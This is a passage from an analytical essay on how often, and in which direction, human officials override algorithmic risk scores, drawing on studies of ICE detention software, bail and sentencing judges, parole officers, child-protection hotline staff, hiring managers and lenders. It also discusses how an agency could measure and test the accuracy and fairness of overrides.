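Underwriters look almost redundant in the fourth column, which uses the US bank supervisors' definitions. The last column shows that they disagree with the score fairly often in the applications they review. Both columns are correct, but only the fourth describes what an average applicant can expect, because 85% of applicants never reach an underwriter. Even when staff have formal discretion over a file, it may make little difference to the outcome. In the German case behind the *SCHUFA* judgment, a low score almost always led to refusal.

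Lenders have several reasons to log low-side and high-side overrides separately. A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, so the lender can later compare the default rate on these loans with that of borrowers just above the cut-off. If the overrides do worse, the underwriters are probably making exceptions for the wrong people. A high-side override refuses an applicant who scored above the cut-off, so there is no loan to track, but the lender may find from the recorded reasons that underwriters refuse one group of applicants for problems they overlook in another. The log also helps a lender check the score, which bank rules on model risk require. If underwriters keep approving low scorers for the same reason, such as a recent medical debt, and those borrowers repay, the lender should probably change the score.

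Limits on overrides help keep a lender's default forecasts accurate. The lender chose its cut-off score by estimating how many borrowers above it would default, and each low-side override (approving an applicant who scored below the cut-off) adds a borrower whom that estimate left out. Limits also restrain staff who earn commission on the loans they approve. But they don't ensure that underwriters use their exceptions for the best cases. An underwriter who has used up her monthly quota by the 20th may have to refuse a better applicant on the 21st.

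### Immigration detention in the United States

The most one-sided overrides on record come from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and detains migrants. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) describes the Risk Classification Assessment, software that ICE adopted in 2012. The government meant it to reduce detention. The tool combines database records with answers from an interview, and rates each person's risk of fleeing and of endangering the public as low, medium or high. It originally gave one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. An ICE supervisor then made the final decision.

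Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that immigration officers overrode the risk assessment's recommendations to release people well over half the time but almost never overrode its recommendations to detain them. He knows of no criminal court where judges overrode detention recommendations so rarely.

On 5 June 2017 ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release, and cut its referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. The software then began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after that date, reasoning that the people ICE arrested would not have changed overnight. The share of people released, either directly or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more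 likely to overrule officers who ordered release.

*Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), written for a lawsuit against ICE, gives figures from ICE's New York office that show how this affected the people whom the tool rated as low risks on both counts. Hausman had worked as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union until 2019, but the figures come from ICE's own spreadsheets.

| Year | Low-risk cases | Release recommended | Released | Bond set |
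|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 62 | 23 |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 | 36 |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 | 1 |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 0 |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 33 | 3 |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The table doesn't match each recommendation with its decision, but it allows minimum estimates of how often officers overrode the tool. In 2017 the tool recommended release 148 times and ICE released 33 people, so officers must have rejected at least 115 of the recommendations, or 78%. In 2013 the tool recommended release for 56 low-risk people and detention for the other 95. That year 85 of them got release or bond, so officers must have overridden at least 29 of the detention recommendations. At least one office, then, once overrode the tool in favour of migrants, but it had largely stopped by 2018.

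### How officers' overrides changed the tool

The tool affected officers' decisions, but officers had already influenced its design through their earlier decisions. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE judged how well the software worked by how often officers overrode it, so its designers had a reason to make the recommendations match what officers already wanted. In *The Human Factor* (2019), Koulish and Calvo counted 19 versions of the algorithm in 1.4 million cases between 2012 and 2016. Throughout that period, officers disagreed with low-risk ratings more often than with high-risk ones, and high rates of disagreement prompted edits.

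Disagreement also changed while the software stayed the same. It roughly halved from 30% in the year after the 2012 presidential election, and rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, in which the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. After he took office, the override rate for people rated a low risk to public safety rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. In June, ICE removed the release recommendation, and the override rate quickly dropped.

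By ICE's own measure, which was how often officers agreed with the tool, the June version was a great improvement. Overrides fell because ICE had removed the recommendation that officers most often rejected. The same fall could have come from a more accurate score or from staff who had stopped checking.

Koulish and Evans attribute the overrides to a punitive culture among officers. That may well be right, but the new administration also wanted to enforce immigration law against everyone, whatever their risk, and some officers may have been doing what their managers wanted. Hausman also notes that ICE officers lack the independence of judges. In Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, an ICE spokesman said that deportation officers always make the final decision, which was formally true under both versions of the software.

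### Criminal courts

Judges' overrides are less uniform. Hausman cites two studies that report override rates in both directions. One of them concerns diversion, a sentence served outside prison or jail.

| Setting | Lenient recommendation overridden | Harsh recommendation overridden |
|---|---|---|
| ICE, before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost never |
| Judges deciding on release | 12% | Over half |
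| Judges deciding on diversion | 57% | 27% |

The judges in the second row tended to be lenient, as the judges in Wisconsin did. So officials who decide about people's liberty don't always override towards the harsher outcome, and any explanation of ICE's overrides has to be consistent with the decisions of courts like this one.

The pattern in Kentucky was closer to ICE's. Figures from the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, show that release without money bail was the default for defendants scored as low or moderate risk, but the median judge granted it to only 37% of them, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time. After the state made the scores mandatory, the release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

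Judges also differ widely in how often they follow recommendations, which a median does not show. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The assigned judge could therefore matter as much to a defendant as the score. Judges who departed from the score often gave more weight than it did to criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. A judge's area, age and previous job helped to predict how often the judge followed the recommendations, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation with any factor they could observe.

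*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports an overall agreement rate of 70% for one trial. A rate like this does not show the direction of the overrides or the differences between judges.

### Why judges ignore some scores

Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, which had introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2020. The state wanted the tool to identify people who could serve their sentences outside prison, but the judges overwhelmingly ignored it.

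Distrust played a part, as most of the judges worried about racial bias or about treating defendants as numbers. One said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." But even judges who liked risk scores in general dismissed this tool. Most wanted more data at sentencing, such as which programmes worked best for people convicted of drug offences.

Judges ignored the tool mainly because it gave them little useful information. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had decided not to show judges the risk scores. The tool only advised them to order more information about low- and high-risk defendants, usually a background report that could take 60 days. In many counties, these reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. In others, the reports already included a different risk score. One judge refused to keep a defendant in jail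 for eight more weeks to wait for a report just because a computer program had recommended it.

Some judges didn't know that the tool existed or where its advice would appear. The commission launched the tool early in the pandemic, when its information campaign stalled, but judges' training also had deeper problems. One judge gave Pruss an interview while attending a virtual training session.

Override rates are harder to compare if some judges never look at the recommendation. Such a judge will still agree with it some of the time by chance, so her record will show both agreements and overrides. An agency would have to know whether she saw the recommendation before counting either as a use of discretion.

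### Why judges cite other scores selectively

In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. These judges saw risk scores and used the scores when it suited them.

Caseload was one reason judges relied on the scores. A hearing typically lasted about five minutes, and judges often received the papers as the clerk called the case. A judge with time to read the file could ask why a defendant had scored so high and decide whether she agreed. But one judge said he found scores most useful when he had just run into court without preparing, because he could go straight to the number.

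Judges also departed from the score when it clashed with their own view of the charge. One judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old man charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score who had carried a gun with an extended magazine. The tool didn't take weapons into account. Each departure can be defended as using information that the score had missed or weighed badly, which is what supporters of human discretion want judges to do.

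The risk of public blame gave judges another reason to be selective. Judges in two of the four courts had to stand for re-election, and those in one described a rule of avoiding decisions that could put them in the next day's newspaper. If a judge releases someone despite a high-risk score and that person commits a violent crime, the score becomes evidence against the judge. Esthappan found no similar political consequence for detaining someone with a low-risk score.

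Judges could also use scores to defend a lenient decision. When a victim wanted a defendant locked up, one judge would sometimes explain that the law and the risk score guided him towards release. Albright, who studied bail in Kentucky, similarly describes lenient recommendations as "cover" for judges. When a score didn't support the decision a judge wanted, she could say "despite the risk score" and give a brief reason. The interviews show what judges were willing to say about themselves, but they can't establish how often any of this changed an outcome.

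### Whether staff must explain an override

Requiring people to explain why they overrode a score deters them from overriding it only if they expect a reader to object to the explanation. ICE officers had to type an explanation each time, and in the spring of 2017 they still rejected almost 40% of recommendations in one category.

For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions across the United States, 48 of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers in Virginia interview defendants in jail, calculate a risk score and send the judge a recommendation. They may override the software's advice if they explain why in a short paragraph, but state guidelines tell them to do this in no more than 15% of cases. One officer who overrode the software freely said that the state had questioned him about it but never punished him.

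Officers can keep their override rate under 15% without following the tool. Some describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances in a note to the court, which can influence the judge without counting as an override. Others change the inputs to the score. One officer told Riley about changing the answers on employment and drug abuse when a defendant was close to a cutoff, to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the new result.

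The tool's definitions leave officers room for discretion when they score a defendant. Two officers in the same agency disagreed about whether a defendant needed 20 or 30 hours of work a week to count as employed. An officer who scores a man with 25 hours as employed may produce a release recommendation, and the record will then show that she followed the tool. An override limit can therefore move discretion to the scoring stage, where nobody counts it.

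Kentucky calculates scores in state-run call centres with a tool that needs no interview, which prevents its pretrial officers from influencing the scores. The officers still write background reports for judges, though, and can choose what to emphasise.

### Blame

Fear of blame can account for much of the one-sidedness, because later events can embarrass an official only if she released the person. Suppose detaining a person costs her one unit of worry, about an overcrowded jail or an unjust decision, and an offence by someone she released would cost her five. If $r$ is the probability of an offence, she releases when

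$$5r < 1,$$

that is, when the risk is below 20%.

A recommendation can change the judge's decision even if it doesn't change her estimate of the risk. In this example, if the tool recommends release, some of the blame for an offence falls on the tool. She then counts an offence as a loss of only four units and releases anyone whose risk is below 25%. If the tool recommends detention, an offence after release will look like the result of her own reckless decision, so she counts it as a loss of ten units and releases only people whose risk is below 10%.

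The officer will override many release recommendations if she thinks most of those people have a risk above 25%, but she will hardly ever override a recommendation to detain. This also explains how ICE officers could reject most release recommendations but release far fewer people once the tool stopped making them. If the officer puts someone's risk at 15%, she releases that person only if the tool recommends it.

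In Riley's interviews, one officer said that in rape cases they would recommend no bond whatever the tool advised, and would rather "let the judge override me". Recommending detention protects the agency but passes the decision to the judge, who then has a second reason to fear releasing the defendant. Another agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that the software's recommendations didn't reflect the opinions of the agency's staff.

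Concerns other than blame may also explain some overrides. Some officers overrode release recommendations for defendants addicted to heroin because they feared the defendants would die at home, a risk the tool wasn't designed to predict. Others distrusted a low score for a defendant charged with arson who had no criminal record, because they thought the score was based on too little information.

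*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in a large US city. Judges who predicted misconduct less accurately than the algorithm became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event that has little bearing on the next defendant's risk, but judges would behave in the same way if the case had reminded them of the risk of bad press.

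The choice that protects an official from blame isn't necessarily the harsher one. If a jail is under a court order to reduce crowding, or the local press campaigns against detaining people for minor offences, an official may get more criticism for detaining someone than for releasing them. This could explain the leniency of some courts. In lending, an underwriter who approves an applicant with a low score can be blamed for any default, which should make her more inclined to refuse. Commission encourages her to approve, and her overrides will depend on which incentive is stronger.

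### Welfare scores

Welfare office staff may find it safest to leave the software's result alone. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could get. Staff could change a profile but reportedly seldom did. They had little time, and changing the result meant taking responsibility for it. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government had set its rules by regulation instead of by statute, and the government ended it the following year.

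The Dutch tax authority used a risk score differently, to choose which claims for childcare benefit its staff should examine. The score didn't recommend refusing anyone, so a low override rate would have meant little. Staff could still clear a family, but the score had already determined which families had to prove their case. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use of whether applicants were Dutch nationals was unlawful and discriminatory. Strict rules made the consequences much worse, because parents who couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the entire benefit. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

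A reviewer who sees only high scorers can't discover which low scorers should have been investigated instead. Finding errors in 30% of high-scoring claims doesn't show that the score is useful, because a random sample of claims might contain errors just as often. The agency can find out only by investigating some low scorers too.

### What an agency would have to publish

To show that its staff exercise independent judgement, an agency would need to publish more than an overall override rate. At a minimum, it would need to publish a table of the number of cases for each combination of recommendation and final decision, with referrals to a supervisor counted separately. If supervisors can reverse an officer's decision, the agency should also report how many reversals went from release to detention and how many went the other way. Otherwise officers might appear willing to override detention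 recommendations even though supervisors cancel most of the releases.

It should also publish the date of every change to the software or cut-off, and the share of people who received each recommendation before and after the change. Without those dates, ICE's low override rate in the second half of 2017 would look like staff agreeing with an improved tool. A count of the scores that staff recalculated after changing an answer would show some of the discretion that Riley found in Virginia.

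Fear of blame can show up in override rates. If an agency's staff reject far more release recommendations in the month after a released person commits a notorious crime, and the people they assess are no more dangerous than before, they are probably reacting to the crime. An agency could publish how often staff override release and detention recommendations each month, so that outsiders could compare the rates with the news. ICE already recorded most of the data needed for this check, but lawyers and researchers had to get it through freedom of information requests.

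## Whether overriding the score makes decisions more accurate

A log of overrides, however detailed, isn't enough to tell whether they were right. The largest studies of hiring and bail suggest that overrides usually make decisions less accurate. But a minority of people improve on the score, and staff at one child protection agency often went against scores that a software fault had distorted.

### Fifteen employers and a three-colour test

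Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms hiring for routine service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms all bought the same online test, which rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the colours and were encouraged to use them, but could hire whomever they liked. The study measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the worker stayed. This matters in such jobs because the firms paid for several weeks of training and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

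The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times. Workers hired with its help stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, after adjusting for differences between sites and periods. Managers were free to ignore the test throughout, so this gain came from using it as advice.

Hoffman and colleagues measured how often managers overrode the score by counting exceptions, which are pairs of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-scoring one and not the higher-scoring one. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible for that pool and number of hires. Suppose five applicants who scored green and five who scored yellow, the lower rating, apply for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Three greens remain unhired, so the yellow hire creates three exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have left all five greens unhired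 and created 15 exceptions, so the manager's exception rate is 3/15, or 20%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers who made exceptions more often hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) above the average, hires stayed for roughly 6% less time. Sites with higher exception rates also gained less from the test, which lengthened stays by only about 9% at a site one standard deviation above the average.

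The pattern remained after Hoffman and colleagues took into account that these managers might have had harder vacancies to fill. At an unpleasant site, good applicants may be scarce and workers may leave quickly whoever hires them. The researchers therefore compared managers at the same site whose applicant pools were similar in size and mix of colours, and adjusted for local unemployment. They also averaged each manager's exception rate over all her pools, typically 18, so that one month of unusually weak green applicants would make little difference.

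Refused offers are a harder problem, because the data record whom the firms hired but not who refused an offer. If every green applicant refuses the job and the manager hires a yellow one, she seems to have overruled the test when she actually followed it. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this mistake is less likely, and the result held.

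Their most direct check used applicants whom a manager passed over one month but the firm hired later. If managers had good reasons for preferring a yellow applicant to a green one, the green should have left the job sooner. The passed-over greens instead stayed about 4% longer than the yellows, though that gap could be chance. Greens passed over for reds stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed about 12% longer. Managers might still have been choosing faster workers who left earlier, but output per hour at six of the firms gave no sign of this.

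No firm assigned discretion at random, so the study can only compare managers with one another. It can't show what would have happened if the firms had allowed no exceptions.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Accuracy is easier to define in bail decisions where the law gives judges a single aim. Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. A tool scored this risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations and were far more likely to reject advice to detain than advice to release.

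A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Only the second kind of disagreement concerns accuracy, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 85% with the lowest scores. The effect of her discretion is

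$$\Delta = M_{\text{judge}} - M_{\text{tool}},$$

where $M_{\text{judge}}$ is the misconduct rate among the people she released and $M_{\text{tool}}$ is the rate among those the tool would have released. If $\Delta$ is positive, her overrides made decisions less accurate.

$M_{\text{tool}}$ is hard to estimate because the tool would have released some people whom judges detained, and no one observed what those people would have done if released. An estimate is possible because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random. For example, among defendants below a given risk score, judges who released 80% might see misconduct in 12% of the people they released, and judges who released 90% might see it in 13%. A straight line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people some judges detained.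 Angelova and colleagues fitted lines like this to the data from all 62 judges at a range of scores.

The estimate is most reliable where some judges already release nearly everyone, because the line then needs only a short extension. Without this method, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

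Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised defendants' misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The results were similar when misconduct included only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence, so the judges probably weren't just concentrating on the most serious risks.

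A less certain estimate is that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the estimated rate if judges had released everyone is only 14.7%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the people they detained would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%. However, the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point. All of that uncertainty is about the 17% of defendants who were detained, so their true rate could be as high as 20%, which would mean that judges detained riskier people than they released.

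### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records, but they used facts outside the score differently. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's decisions from the information the tool also had. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as did the experts Dawes studied. The better judges did better than theirs, which suggests that the extra facts helped them.

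Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, although these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race, and the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources. Experience on the bench made no measurable difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

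When releasing defendants, the better judges were also about 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol, while the weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge could achieve a low misconduct rate without being any better at predicting who is dangerous. Defendants and the public would still benefit, but the judge's skill would be in managing risk, which a court could perhaps teach or make routine.

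The gap between judges in how well they override the score was fairly stable from the first half of their cases to the second, so it was not mainly luck. But the estimates for individual judges are imprecise, so a court could know that some of its judges override well without being able to tell reliably which ones should keep that discretion.

These judges also had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the tool's data. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. Judges who do ask questions might have more to add.

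### Sentencing and parole

Scores can change decisions without improving outcomes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges in Virginia who saw risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. An earlier version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. Even so, adopting the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they had aims other than the one the tool served. At sentencing, unlike at bail, judges may legitimately have other aims, such as punishing a serious offence, so an override that doesn't reduce reoffending is not necessarily a mistake.

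The results for parole look better for discretion. *Striking a Balance*, a working paper by Assamidanov and Powell (2023), examines people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Powell works for the state agency that supervises them. A tool scored each parolee from 1 to 10 and recommended one of three levels of supervision, but the parole officer could choose a different level. The paper focuses on 8,352 people whose scores were close to a cutoff between recommended levels.

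| Officer's decision | Parolees | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose closer supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

Officers chose which parolees to move, so these raw rates don't show what effect the overrides had. To estimate that effect, Assamidanov and Powell used the random assignment of officers to parolees. They conclude that overrides towards closer supervision reduced reoffending, while overrides towards lighter supervision had no significant effect on it and reduced the agency's workload.

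A parole override changes how the agency treats someone, and that treatment may matter more than which person the officer chose. If closer supervision reduces arrests for everybody near the threshold, the agency could get the same benefit by moving the threshold or choosing people at random. Crediting the officers' judgement would require evidence that the people they picked benefited more than others with the same scores would have.

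### Staff who saw the wrong scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a software fault to test directly whether staff notice errors in automated scores. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores calls to its child protection hotline from 1 to 20. Staff decide which calls to investigate, but they need a supervisor's approval to turn away the highest-risk calls, which the tool flags. After the county launched the tool in August 2016, the fault made some of its inputs come back as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

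Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. They seem to have been better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the investigated families. In this score range, they accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

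These staff did respond to the tool. Before the launch they investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. This matters because staff who ignored the tool completely would also have seemed good at resisting its errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the correct records in the county's own system and had experience deciding without a score. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. A list of its inputs might have revealed the fault, but it might equally have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the original records.

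In this study, a score was "wrong" if the model would have produced a different one from correct data. The results are therefore good evidence that people can catch bad inputs, but they don't show whether staff can tell when the model is wrong about a family whose data are accurate. Staff also investigated most of the calls flagged by mistake, though some of those calls may have warranted investigation for reasons other than the score.

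### Giving recruiters more information

If overrides are useful because people have information the score lacks, recruiters who know more about candidates should choose better. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, using interviews conducted by AI software. Two of the authors are affiliated with micro1, which developed the software.

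In the first experiment, 1,108 candidates for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate either to recruiters who saw the CV and a score based on matching keywords, or to recruiters who also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted, without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the manager's interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The estimated gain is 17.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 point to 34.

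The second experiment made the AI interview part of the normal process for a junior job that attracted 34,493 applications. The gain was 20 points with a standard error of 11.8, so it could be due to chance. Only about a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview completed it, so the recruiters were also choosing from a different and perhaps more motivated group.

In the first experiment, recruiters with the report chose people with lower keyword scores but stronger skills in the AI interview. They departed from the keyword score, a weak measure, because they had better information, and the hiring manager tended to agree with their choices. But that information was also an automated assessment, and the recruiters may simply have followed it. Neither experiment had software draw up a shortlist alone, so they can't separate the recruiters' contribution from the report's. Both also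 ended at the hiring manager's interview, so they can't show who would have done the job well.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is the kind of mistake people were trying to catch. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish tasks with an answer that a person could in principle know from tasks that involve predicting behaviour. Hotline staff could look up a family's history and see that a low score made no sense, whereas a bail judge can't look up whether a defendant will come to court in March. This suggests that reviewers should spend their time checking the facts behind a score and be slower to overrule a forecast based on correct facts.

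The quality of the score matters too. Suppose a reviewer's own judgement is right with probability $h$ and the tool's with probability $t$, their errors are independent, and each case has two possible answers. When they disagree, the probability that the reviewer is right is

$$\frac{h(1-t)}{h(1-t) + (1-h)t}.$$

If a reviewer is right 80% of the time and the tool 70%, she is right in 63% of their disagreements and should trust herself. If the tool improves to 90%, she is right in only 31% of them, even though her skill hasn't changed. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the nearly perfect tool were in this position. The bail judges' tool was a simple points system, but it was also fairly good. A modern machine-learning model would have reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points.

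The same reviewer can still improve on the 90%-accurate tool if she overrides it only when she is unusually sure. Suppose she has found a proven error in the file, and her judgement in such cases is right 98% of the time. When she and the tool disagree in these cases, she is right 84% of the time. Her overall accuracy matters less than her ability to tell these cases from those where she only has a hunch.

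Counting overrides is a poor way to tell whether they make decisions more accurate. In Hoffman and colleagues' data, managers who made the most exceptions did worse, so limiting exceptions might have helped those firms. But among the bail judges, how often a judge overrode the tool did not predict how well she overrode it, so a cap would have restrained judges who overrode it well along with those who did so badly.

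People who override scores also need to learn from their mistakes, and many can't. The managers in the 15 firms generally didn't supervise the workers they hired, so a manager who kept choosing the wrong yellow-rated applicants might never have found out. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, though this feedback would leave out the defendants the judges had detained.

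Better incentives might also help. Hoffman and colleagues suggest tying managers' pay more closely to performance. That would discourage favouritism, but it would help less when managers sincerely misjudge people. Dell'Acqua's recruiters still made needless overrides even though he offered them a bonus for accuracy.

### How to test overrides in one workplace

These differences make it risky for a lender to assume that its own officers resemble the bail judges or the hotline staff. The lender could test this with an experiment on applicants near the cut-off, where a wrong decision usually costs least.

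Take the invented lender again, with its £1,000 gain on each repaid loan and £4,000 loss on each default. It selects 3,000 applicants who narrowly miss the cut-off and divides them at random into three groups of 1,000. In the first group, it follows the score and refuses everyone. In the second, an officer reads the files and approves anyone she thinks the score has misjudged. In the third, the lender approves as many people as she did, but picks them by lottery. The results might look like this:

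| Who decides | Loans | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | £0 |
| Officer | 200 | 24 (12%) | £80,000 |
| Lottery | 200 | 50 (25%) | −£50,000 |

The officer earns the lender £80,000 more than it would have made by following the score, before deducting her wages. The lottery shows that this gain comes from her choice of applicants. If the loans granted by lottery had also defaulted at 12%, the lender should have lowered its cut-off instead.

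In this example the lottery costs £50,000. A smaller one would cost less but might be inconclusive. The difference between 24 and 50 defaults is clearly significant, with a $z$ of about 3.3, but with a tenth as many loans and the same default rates, $z$ would be only about 1.1. Small organisations would need to run the experiment for several years or combine their results with others'.

Loan officers also refuse some applicants who score above the cut-off. To test these overrides, the lender can record each refusal an officer wants to make and then approve a random half of those applicants anyway. If the approved applicants repay as often as other borrowers with the same scores, the officer's refusals are costing the lender money and denying people loans for no good reason.

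An employer could run similar experiments with borderline applicants and follow the people it hires for a year. Whoever rates their work shouldn't know how the employer chose them, just as the hiring managers in Aka and colleagues' experiments didn't know what the recruiters had seen. A court can't choose at random whom to jail, but it can assign judges to cases at random and release enough data for researchers to repeat Angelova and colleagues' comparison.

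## Whether overriding the score widens or narrows group differences

Staff can produce unequal decisions by making most of their exceptions for one group, even if the score treats both groups equally. They can also make decisions fairer by correcting a score that treats the groups unequally. In this invented example, an employer scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, using either a tool that treats them equally or one that favours group A.

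| Tool | Group | Tool recommends | Staff add | Staff remove | Finally advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A | 50 | 9 | 5 | 54 |
| Equal | B | 50 | 2 | 12 | 40 |
| Unequal | A | 50 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
| Unequal | B | 35 | 11 | 3 | 43 |

Overrides lower the impact ratio from 1.00 to 0.74 with the equal tool and raise it from 0.70 to 0.93 with the unequal one. Staff override 14 recommendations per 100 in every row, so the employer couldn't tell from its override rate whether overrides widen or narrow the gap between groups, even if it calculated the rate separately for each group.

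Bail judges in Kentucky behaved more like the staff in the top half of the table. Child protection staff in Pennsylvania appeared to behave like those in the bottom half, though the resemblance is partly misleading.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a Kentucky law of June 2011 to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. Before the law, a court officer could tell the judge by phone whether a defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. The law did not change how risk was calculated, but it recommended release without money bail ("lenient bail") for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison group.

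After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. To estimate the effect on marginal cases, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below the line were already 6.1 points more likely to get lenient bail, partly because judges heard a milder label. Afterwards the difference was 13.7 points, so the recommendation itself added 7.6 points. That is almost half the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants just above the line. Some judges may not have asked for the risk level until the law made them consider it, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 6.2 points.

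Judges who already knew the risk level learned nothing new about a defendant from the recommendation, so better prediction can't easily explain the change. Albright attributes it to reputational cover, the shift of blame described earlier. If a released defendant commits misconduct, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature that set it. The results fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if judges simply felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes.

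The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Before the law, judges gave lenient bail about equally often to Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to get it, and the gap appeared even between defendants with identical scores. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed it, the gap across all defendants would still have been 3.3 points because Black defendants had somewhat higher scores, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

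Most of this racial difference came from differences between judges. Suppose one judge sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants and follows the recommendation for lenient bail for 70% of each group, while another sees 50 of each and follows it for 40% of each group. Together they give lenient bail to 59% of white defendants and 45% of Black defendants, though neither treats the two groups differently. When Albright compared defendants who came before the same judge, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about 4 percentage points less.

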